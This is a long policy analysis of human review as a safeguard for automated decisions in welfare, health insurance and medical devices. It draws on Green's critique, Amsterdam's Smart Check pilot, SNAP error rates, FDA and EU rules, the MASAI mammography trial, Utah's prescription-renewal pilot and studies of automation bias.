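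This reply is convincing about incentives, but it doesn't rule out habit as a cause. Reviewers can stop noticing errors even when their manager wants to hear about them, and more money may not help unless the agency spends it on something that keeps them alert. The funding explanation may also be too broad, since almost any improvement to a screen or a training course costs money, and one could therefore blame every failure on a lack of funding.

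An agency could test whether daily targets limit how many errors reviewers catch by dropping the target in one office for three months and keeping it in another, with the same software and rules in both. It could plant 200 wrong decisions in each office's queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If the office without a target caught 80 per cent and the other 70, the difference would be just large enough that chance would be an unlikely explanation. If both caught 70 per cent, the agency would have good reason to examine the reviewers' screen or training before hiring more staff.

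## The view that case-by-case review is the wrong safeguard

A fourth group questions whether the agency should rely on reviewers to find wrong decisions. They think it should test software before using it, audit it while it runs, correct the rules that produce errors, and sometimes decide not to automate. This approach is attractive when caseloads grow, because testing the software or checking a random sample takes about the same work however many decisions there are.

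*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) sets out the argument in detail and surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the software's result. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, which broadly means that the person can disagree with the software, understands it and also weighs other information.

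Green thinks that restricting solely automated decisions, giving officials discretion and requiring "meaningful" oversight are all unreliable safeguards. A restriction on solely automated decisions doesn't affect systems in which an official already signs, and it gives other agencies a reason to add a signature. Discretion helps only if people override the software in the right cases, and Green cites research in which they rejected good advice and followed bad advice. For example, judges in several parts of the United States often detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended releasing before trial. He doesn't expect much from "meaningful" oversight either, because explanations can make people trust recommendations even when they are wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

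Green also finds the idea of oversight contradictory. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making their own. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, but upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence.

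This argument is weaker for much of the software in welfare. An employee with payslips could work out what someone owed better than Robodebt's averaging did, and Margaret's assessor can know about bad days that the points table doesn't record. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's call screeners overrode many wrong scores. His evidence is a good reason not to assume that reviewers will catch errors, but it doesn't show that they can't.

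Green also objects that a nominal reviewer protects the institution from blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers had investigated badly, but Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had put such a system into use. Austria's employment service similarly praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it.

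### Justifying the system first

Green wants an agency to justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before using it, and then to obtain public approval. He doesn't want to remove people from decisions.

The agency would first rule out uses that no improvement in accuracy could make acceptable, which for Green include facial recognition by the police. It would then consider how much the decision depends on discretion, and whether tests show that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes. Green combines the answers as follows:

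| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides all or most of it | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and software to work together must also show that the combination improves decisions. He suggests testing it with members of the public, then with the staff who would use it. Only after these tests would the public or an elected body decide whether to approve it, and the agency would monitor it after launch. His local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. Federal and state agencies could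 publish their plans for public comment, as US agencies already do with new regulations.

### Testing before use in Amsterdam

Amsterdam did much of what Green asks when it developed Smart Check, a predictive model for screening welfare applications. Normally a caseworker sends applications that look doubtful to an investigator, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped Smart Check would flag fewer people and find more of the real errors.

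Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

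To test for bias, the city had to choose a definition of fairness, and it decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of applicants in every group. In one set of results, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones, so by that definition it was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. But 33.3 per cent of its flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 39.6 per cent of its flags on Dutch ones, which looks unfair to the Dutch. Both results are correct, because the model flagged 53 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 per cent of Dutch ones. A reviewer looking at a single file could not discover this or decide which kind of fairness matters more.

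The city adjusted the weights of cases in the training data until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at about the same rate. In 2023 it tried the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding errors. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

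The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports better performance than the old method, fewer wrong flags and an inconclusive bias test. The bias test may have been inconclusive because the pilot was small. If the model had wrongly flagged 72 of 800 men and 88 of 800 women, the rate for women would have been 22 per cent higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The disagreement about performance is harder to resolve, partly because the journalists' accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot.

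Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

The pilot let the city abandon Smart Check before using it on everyone. But the model had passed its tests on old applications, so an agency that tested only on past cases would have launched it. The city also went ahead without the public approval that Green's second stage requires. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, had called for an end to the project. It considered the algorithm disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. City council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and the city didn't ask them to vote on it first.

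Amsterdam then went back to screening by caseworkers, which the city had found in its own tests to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called going back "a bit like no decision".

### Auditing people and software together

An audit of a working system can cover the people in it as well as the software. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that finds candidates for employers. An analyst there turns each vacancy into search terms, runs them through the commercial platform TalentClue and picks a shortlist from the results. Galdón-Clavell divided the process into seven stages, from when the vacancy arrives to when the employer chooses, and analysed about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022.

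Men and women did equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 79 per cent of the men's rate, just below the 80 per cent that US guidelines use as a warning sign. Candidates aged 55 and over were missing from the process altogether, although they made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. A rule or a gap in the records probably explains their absence, since analysts working separately were unlikely to all reject every older candidate. Human analysts had chosen every shortlist, but they had little chance of noticing either pattern while handling one vacancy at a time.

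Galdón-Clavell could measure these gaps but had limited means of explaining them. TalentClue's supplier kept its matching method secret, and the agency recorded neither the profiles a search left out nor the analysts' reasons for rejecting someone. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, which might account for some of the differences. An agency that wants to rely on audits therefore has to keep such records from the start and secure access to the software at the time of purchase.

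The timing of an audit also matters. The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of either year alone would have been misleading. The results appeared four years after the data ended, too late to help most people who had missed out on a job.

### Sampling food assistance

SNAP, the US food assistance programme, checks a sample of its decisions every year. Under federal regulations (eCFR), each state draws one sample of active cases, which are households receiving benefits, and another of negative cases, such as refusals. For active cases, reviewers re-examine the household's members, income and deductions, according to the anti-hunger organisation FRAC (2026). They compare what the household received in one month with what it should have received, according to *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026) from APHSA, the state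 agencies' association. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then re-examines some of each state's cases and uses both sets of findings to calculate the official payment error rate, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*.

payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ benefits paid

SNAP's payment error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so a state that gives one household $50 too much and another $50 too little has made $100 of errors. The national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion, according to USDA (2026). CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* reports that underpayments made up 1.33 percentage points of it. The rate includes honest mistakes by families and caseworkers, so it doesn't measure fraud.

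The federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but in most cases states with high error rates must contribute from October 2027. According to Legis1, states with error rates below 6 per cent will pay nothing, those from 6 to 7.99 per cent will pay 5 per cent of benefits, those from 8 to 9.99 per cent will pay 10 per cent, and those at 10 per cent or above will pay 15 per cent. Only nine states and the US Virgin Islands were below 6 per cent in 2025. For the first year, states can choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates, according to Grocery Dive. A farm bill before the Senate would delay the start to October 2028 and later raise the top share to 20 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill*.

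Suppose a state pays out $2 billion a year in SNAP benefits. It would owe $200 million with an error rate of 9.9 per cent and $300 million with a rate of 10.1 per cent, although the difference in wrong payments is only $4 million. Brookings' *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* points out that the rates are estimates with a margin of error, so chance variation in the sample could determine how much the state owes.

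A rule that makes governments pay for errors covers only some errors, though it might appeal to people who blame policy and money for poor review. The error rate that determines what a state pays goes up if the state pays an eligible family $50 too little, but not if it wrongly refuses the family altogether, as CBPP (2026), a think tank that opposes the cost-sharing, points out. The federal government also checks states' error rates for negative cases, which include refusals, but those rates don't affect what a state pays. States now have a financial reason to refuse a family whose documents leave room for doubt.

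It is too early to know how many states will act on that incentive. CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* reports that caseloads in some states have fallen by 10 per cent or more in a year, more than CBPP would expect from the law's other cuts. States acting on the incentive could explain this, but a falling caseload doesn't show how many of the people who left were eligible. The 2025 error rates don't show whether states are responding either, because APHSA (2026) says they mostly reflect how states worked before the law passed. The federal share of states' administrative costs fell from 50 to 25 per cent in October 2026, leaving states with less money to improve accuracy by checking cases properly.

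States may also be tempted to influence the sample results. An old federal memo, FNS's *SNAP QC Update*, describes states rechecking only the cases in which a reviewer had found an error. This clears some of those cases but can't catch errors missed in the cases marked correct, so it lowers the estimated error rate without changing the real one.

### Automating where there is nothing to judge

Some laws let software decide a case alone if the decision requires no judgement, and have a person review the decision if someone objects. In Germany, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code (SGB X) has allowed this since 2017. An authority may fully automate a decision if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. But it must consider relevant facts that the claimant reports and the automated process would miss. For example, if a claimant writes on her form that she couldn't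 cross the room on Tuesday, the authority can't ignore it because the software has no field for it. A claimant who disagrees can file an objection, normally within a month, and the authority must reconsider.

Unlike Germany's general administrative law, the section doesn't expressly exclude discretionary decisions, but a need for discretion would normally be a reason to involve an official.

Finland introduced general rules on automated decisions in May 2023. An authority can automate a decision if it needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the parts that do. People must write the decision rules in advance, which excludes models that learn their own criteria. The person affected must be able to ask for a correction free of charge. The authority must formally approve the automation before using it, so responsibility lies with those who approved the rules.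 This partly answers Green's worry that a clerk will take the blame.

Both countries come close to the category in Green's table where a trustworthy algorithm handles decisions that need little discretion. But a parliament can remove discretion by writing a points table into law. Margaret's eight hours then follow from her points, and formally nothing is left to judge, although someone who knew her would see that eight hours weren't enough. Green's test is more demanding because it depends on whether a good decision needs discretion, whatever the current rules allow.

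### The person behind the average

Reviewing a sample of cases can give an accurate error rate, but if someone has wrongly lost their income, nobody may ever look at their case again unless it is in the sample.

Supporters can reply that case-by-case review also leaves most errors uncorrected, since the invented agency's reviewers caught only 42 per cent. A sample can lead to a much larger correction if it reveals a pattern. If auditors found that the questionnaire had underrated 3,000 people with fluctuating conditions, the agency could add a question about bad days and reassess all of them, including Margaret, who was never in the sample and didn't appeal. But the agency would have to act on the pattern, which Centrelink failed to do after its tribunal defeats over Robodebt. Isolated mistakes, such as a typing error in one person's income, would also remain because they form no pattern.

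Objection procedures help individuals, but relatively few people use them. Green criticises the right to human review on request because people can use it only after the harm has begun, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so. An agency could reduce these problems by continuing payments while it considers an objection, and by checking a larger share of refusals than of approvals.

The other objection is that case-by-case review lets officials resist when the institution itself is at fault. If an official must approve each decision to stop a payment or demand a debt, that official can refuse, complain to a superior or tell a journalist. A government that wants to run a scheme like Robodebt could ignore an audit or keep it secret, but it would find it harder to proceed without the cooperation of thousands of employees who had to sign the demands. Green's proposal relies on a requirement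 for public approval to stop such schemes, and a government with a majority may well get that approval.

Officials don't often use this power, though. The HMRC staff who suspended child benefit by hand had little evidence to support an objection. Green also cites research in which automation weakened people's sense of responsibility for their actions. An official can realistically refuse only if she can see what is wrong and won't lose her job for saying so.

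An agency could combine the approaches by having a person review the most serious decisions and relying on tests and samples for the rest. In the invented agency, 60,000 decisions a year would stop somebody's only income. Reviewing each for 45 minutes would take 45,000 of the agency's 75,000 reviewer hours, and the sample would take about 4,400 more. If the caseload doubled, reviewing the most serious decisions would take 90,000 hours, which is more than the agency has.

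## How the rules for medical and care AI treat human review

Green wants agencies to show that a person and software make better decisions together before they rely on the combination. American manufacturers of some X-ray software already have to do this by testing doctors with and without the software and showing that they perform better with it. The agency that calculated Margaret's eight hours of care did not have to provide any such evidence.

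In many cases, only a doctor or another qualified professional at a US health insurer may refuse a treatment on medical grounds, but nobody has to test how well that person notices the software's mistakes. Welfare agencies rarely have to use qualified reviewers or test how well they notice such mistakes.

### When software can skip the regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, and software can count as a device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors and other health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

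1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, symptoms and individual test results.
3. It gives a professional recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs and how it reaches its recommendations. They should also describe how well it performed in clinical studies, so that a doctor can tell whether the results apply to her patients. She should also see what is missing or unusual in each patient's data. FDA recommends putting the most relevant information first, because too much information can overwhelm people.

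FDA doesn't expect doctors to be able to review software's advice independently in an emergency, when they have little time and automation bias increases. So software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid the device rules, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

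This test depends on the urgency of the decision, not the doctor's workload. Software that makes recommendations about routine cholesterol treatment can still qualify even if a doctor with 40 patients to see before lunch has only ten seconds for a recommendation. In one example, FDA assumes the doctor will have enough time and training to understand the guidelines behind the advice. A developer can write that assumption into the instructions, but the hospital decides how many patients the doctor sees.

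The FDA has also said it won't enforce the device rules against software for giving a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt. A doctor given a list of options has to choose among them, but she could accept a single recommendation with one click, as Margaret's assessor did. She would also need to know the alternatives to judge whether only one was appropriate.

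### Testing doctors with and without the software

Software that analyses images can't use this exemption. Its manufacturer often seeks clearance through the 510(k) process by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, lung nodules on X-rays or tooth decay, federal rules also require results showing that the device improves its users' performance. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes how to obtain these results.

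In a typical study, a group of doctors interprets the same images with and without the software. If the software's marks are available throughout, FDA recommends at least four weeks between the two sessions so that the doctors don't remember the cases. If the software acts as a second reader, the doctors interpret each image before they see the marks. The manufacturer compares their answers with a reference standard, its best evidence of who has the disease. It reports sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the doctors identify, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom they clear.

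Sensitivity and specificity can move in opposite directions. Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes extracts from FDA clearances, gives the results for Overjet PARL Assist, which marks dark areas around the roots of teeth that may indicate infection. With the software, readers' sensitivity rose by 13.6 percentage points, while their specificity fell from 83.2 to 76.1 per cent. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays showed such an area, the readers would find about 14 more of them and raise about 64 more false alarms. A test of the software alone couldn't have measured either change, because both depend on how people respond to its marks.

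Even a good study can't reproduce a doctor's normal working day. The FDA lets manufacturers include more diseased cases in their studies than doctors usually see, and warns that this is likely to change how well the doctors perform. Doctors who find an abnormality on every third image probably look harder than those who find one in every 200 images. FDA clearance also doesn't limit how many images a hospital later gives each radiologist.

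In April 2026, FDA refused to exempt several types of radiology AI from clearance. The developer Harrison.ai had petitioned for the exemption, arguing that radiologists readily notice changes in a device that affect safety. FDA disagreed, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. A patient's correct diagnosis may not emerge until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. With a screening mammogram, a biopsy is often needed to tell a correct warning from a false one.

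The FDA had also reviewed several years of cleared applications for one type of device. It had put every application on hold at some stage, partly because of problems with the tests or their results, although many came from manufacturers with an earlier clearance. It also had doubts about monitoring devices after their sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. If trained radiologists who can see the whole image aren't a sufficient safeguard, a benefits caseworker with a score and a claim form is unlikely to be one.

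### The EU adds a second set of rules

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device, and most such AI needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, needing that assessment also makes these products high-risk under the AI Act. Manufacturers will therefore have to meet the act's requirements on human oversight as well as the device rules.

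The AI Omnibus postponed those requirements for medical devices until 2 August 2028, eight months later than for welfare, as Kowalski explains in *AI Act* (2026). Manufacturers may not have to meet all of them even then. Industry associations wanted medical AI to come under device law alone, and the European Parliament had proposed something similar. The final law didn't include this change, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it reduced the AI Act duties on machinery.

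The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has also proposed a revision of medical device law that would leave the AI Act only a small role in medicine. Team-NB, which represents notified bodies, warns that its members may need a new designation under the AI Act and that lawmakers have left too little time to obtain it.

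Neither law has a general requirement for a reader study like the American one. Manufacturers must provide clinical evidence that a device works as intended, but they don't always have to compare how doctors perform with and without it. Both laws would probably cover an AI system that read Margaret's brain scan, but probably neither would cover the points table that sets her care hours.

### Only a professional may refuse

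Medicare is the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Many of them get their coverage from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. Under federal regulations, before one of these insurers refuses all or part of a treatment as medically unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with relevant expertise must review the request. If the patient appeals, a physician who took no part in the first decision must review the refusal. If the insurer still refuses, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask.

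Insurers may use AI to help with these decisions, but the federal agency that runs Medicare has indicated that the tools must account for the patient's condition and their doctor's recommendations, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Suppose software calculates that people with a broken hip typically need 17 days in a nursing home. The insurer can't stop paying on day 17 for that reason alone, because a patient with an infected wound may need to stay longer.

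California applied a similar rule to much of its private insurance with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on 1 January 2025. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Bipartisan Revolt Against Algorithmic Denials*, insurers may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity unless a licensed physician with relevant expertise makes the decision. The statute also allows the decision to be made by another licensed professional who is competent to judge the clinical issues. It covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by using fixed rules instead of machine learning.

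The states that followed require different amounts of human work. Arizona's law, in force since 1 July 2026, is among the stricter ones. It requires a medical director licensed in the state to put each denial of prior authorisation on medical grounds in writing and explain it, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. Nebraska only forbids insurers to base such a denial solely on AI output, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). An insurer there could perhaps comply by adding a brief human check, much as an official's signature can take a welfare decision outside Article 22.

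Maryland requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used AI or other software in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association. The state's insurance regulator could use these reports to look for insurers that refuse coverage unusually often when they use software. But the reports won't show how many refusals were wrong.

Seven more states passed laws in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Washington's took effect on 11 June, Iowa's on 1 July and Alabama's on 1 October. The Colorado, Georgia and Utah laws start on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois law starts a year later. Alabama also requires insurers to disclose when they use AI in a review, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

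PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* gives a slightly different list that includes Indiana, where AI can no longer be the sole basis for downcoding, which means paying a claim as if the treatment had been simpler. The article also reports that bills in Louisiana and New Hampshire failed.

State laws leave out many patients because federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and largely prevents them from regulating Medicare Advantage plans.

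The insurer rules mainly protect people from refusals, so software can usually approve a treatment without a reviewer. That saves professionals' time, but neither the Medicare rule nor California's law sets a minimum review time for each refusal. An insurer whose requests doubled could therefore comply without hiring another doctor. The wording of a law can't establish whether requiring a signature changes what insurers refuse.

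### Fewer readers for most mammograms

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could reduce this human review by identifying mammograms that only one radiologist needed to read.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each woman's mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second radiologist read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

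With AI support, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and they found 29 per cent more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. Double reading takes about 2,000 readings for every 1,000 women, so a 44 per cent cut leaves about 1,120.

But a programme could find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones. Some of the additional cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms for years. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

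HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, according to epocrates.

The widely reported 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers is weak evidence of a benefit. It comes from roughly 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. The researchers set out to show that screening with AI wasn't appreciably worse, and they succeeded. The AI group also had 21 per cent fewer large interval tumours, but that comparison involves even fewer women.

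The MASAI trial's researchers think its results could justify using AI in screening, particularly where health workers are scarce, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. That seems reasonable for programmes like Sweden's. But the trial tested a reduction from two expert readers to one for most women, whereas many welfare agencies want to go from one reviewer to none.

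### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a 12-month pilot that aims to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor, using software from the company Doctronic. It covers nearly 200 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*.

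The software checks for new warning signs and drug interactions. If it finds none, it sends the renewal directly to a pharmacy. It refers unusual or uncertain cases to a clinician, and patients it doesn't clear can have a free video consultation with a doctor (Medical Economics, 2026).

Doctors check every renewal at first and fewer later, but published accounts differ on whether the first phase covers 250 cases in each class of drug or 250 overall. Medical Economics reports that doctors review the first 250 decisions in each class before the software can act alone in that class. Fortune (2026) also gives 250 for each category of medication, followed by checks on 10 per cent of later cases. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes a first phase of 250 patients in total. Doctors then review the renewals of the next 1,000 patients, but only after the software has decided. Drug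 Topics (2026) also counts the first 250 requests overall.

If the total is 250, doctors will have checked little more than one renewal per drug on average before the software starts renewing prescriptions without prior approval. Even if doctors check 250 renewals in a single class and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. At that rate, 20,000 renewals would include 240 serious errors. Doctors checking a random 10 per cent afterwards would find about 24 of them, assuming they missed none in that sample, and some patients might already have taken the drug. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of people could use the system in its first year.

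Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reported in May that initial results suggested the programme was working. High agreement between the doctors and the software would be encouraging but wouldn't show that renewals were safe. If a patient forgets to mention a new medicine and it isn't in the records, a doctor who reviews the same information will miss it too. Utah would also need to know how many patients had side effects or went to hospital, and how many would have gone without their medicine if they had needed an appointment.

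The clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the pilot took them by surprise. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the state's Medical Licensing Board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Doctors have an interest in keeping this work, but they also see what happens when a prescription is wrong.

In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen have questioned the pilot's efficacy and legality. One difficulty may be that the FDA's exemption covers software that advises professionals, not software that serves patients directly. Utah can relax its own rules for a pilot, but it can't waive federal device law.

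Despite these doubts, a welfare agency could copy the idea of reducing checks in stages. A caseworker could decide the first few hundred claims of each type before seeing the software's results, and the agency could reduce the checks only if those results rarely differed from the caseworker's decisions. HMRC did almost the opposite when it expanded its child benefit checks without experienced staff.

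### The rules side by side

The three bodies of rules also differ in who is liable for a mistake. A patient harmed by defective software may be able to sue the manufacturer, but if a doctor or hospital used the software carelessly, they may be liable instead. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, expressly cover software.

A US insurer that wrongly refuses treatment can face penalties from a regulator. But in court, people insured through a private employer can usually recover only the refused benefit, not compensation for becoming sicker without it. A welfare agency that makes a wrong decision normally has to correct it and pay what it owes. Someone who lost their home in the meantime generally has to claim damages separately, and settlements as large as Robodebt's are unusual.

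| | Medical devices | US insurers' coverage decisions | Welfare decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test the person and software together? | In the US, the manufacturer, for some imaging software. In the EU, the manufacturer must provide clinical evidence but not always this comparison | Usually nobody | Usually nobody |
| Who may refuse? | The doctor decides on treatment, and the device informs the decision | A qualified professional under the Medicare Advantage, California and Arizona rules. Some states only forbid refusals based solely on AI | An official or the software, depending on the programme |
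| What counts as review? | For the US exemption, the professional must be able to check the basis of the advice. In the EU from August 2028, a person must be able to understand and reject the output | A professional considers the patient's own condition before the insurer refuses | "Meaningful" involvement in the EU and UK, with no minimum time. In the US, often a hearing after the decision |
| Who is liable? | The manufacturer for defects, and the doctor or hospital for careless use | The insurer, often only for the refused benefit | The agency, usually for the money or care it owes |

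Welfare agencies could learn most from the first row. Before buying the software that set Margaret's hours, an agency could have asked a group of assessors to judge the same 200 people with and without it. If the assessors had recognised fewer fluctuating conditions when they could see the software's figure, the agency would have known about the problem before any claimant lost hours. The insurer rule that software alone can't issue a refusal would be easier to adopt, but the assessor who confirmed Margaret's eight hours would satisfy many versions of it.

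### Why a missed tumour is easier to count

The MASAI researchers could count interval cancers because a missed tumour usually grows until a doctor finds it, but no register records that Margaret should have had six more hours of care. If she falls while trying to wash alone, the hospital will treat it as an accident, and the agency that set her hours may never hear of it.

A radiologist also has the image that contains the evidence, while Margaret's assessor sees her for one morning. A hospital doesn't save money by overlooking a tumour, whereas an insurer or a welfare agency can save money by refusing a claim. A review procedure that works well in a radiology department may therefore be less effective in a benefits office, even with equally capable staff.

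This contrast has exceptions. Daniel's payslips could prove that he owed nothing as firmly as a biopsy can confirm a cancer, while an insurer's doctor has to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, which no laboratory test can settle. Even device studies sometimes use expert opinion as the reference standard. In the Overjet study, the correct answers were the ones three root canal specialists had agreed on.

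A welfare agency could do something similar. Three experienced assessors could each visit Margaret on a different day and then agree on her hours. With a few hundred such cases, the agency could check whether its ordinary assessors came closer to the panel's answers with or without the software.

But the agency would first have to decide what to ask the panel. If it asked whether the assessor had applied the points table correctly to what she saw, the panel would have to accept the eight hours. If it asked how much care Margaret needs, the panel could find the fault in the table, and the agency might then learn that it can't afford the care its claimants need.

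## Can reviewers catch the machine's errors?

The example of the invented agency assumed that reviewers notice 70 per cent of the wrong decisions that reach them. If they noticed only 20 per cent, they would correct 4,800 of the 24,000 errors in the flagged cases instead of 16,800. People who blame design expect a better procedure to raise this share. Green and other sceptics expect the share to stay low and reviewers to overturn some correct decisions as well.

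Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant a wrong suggestion and count how many doctors accept it.

### Doctors and planted mistakes

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

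| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions clearly misled them. But even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating to about 18 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have rated 28 of the last 40 correctly. If the percentages in the table hold for those 40, the very experienced radiologists averaged 28.5 and the inexperienced ones 24.7, so the inexperienced ones would have done better by not thinking about it. (A rating that is one step off may make little difference to a patient, though.)

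The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any. A simulated diagnosis study with 223 healthcare professionals included that baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that incorrect AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10 per cent or less.

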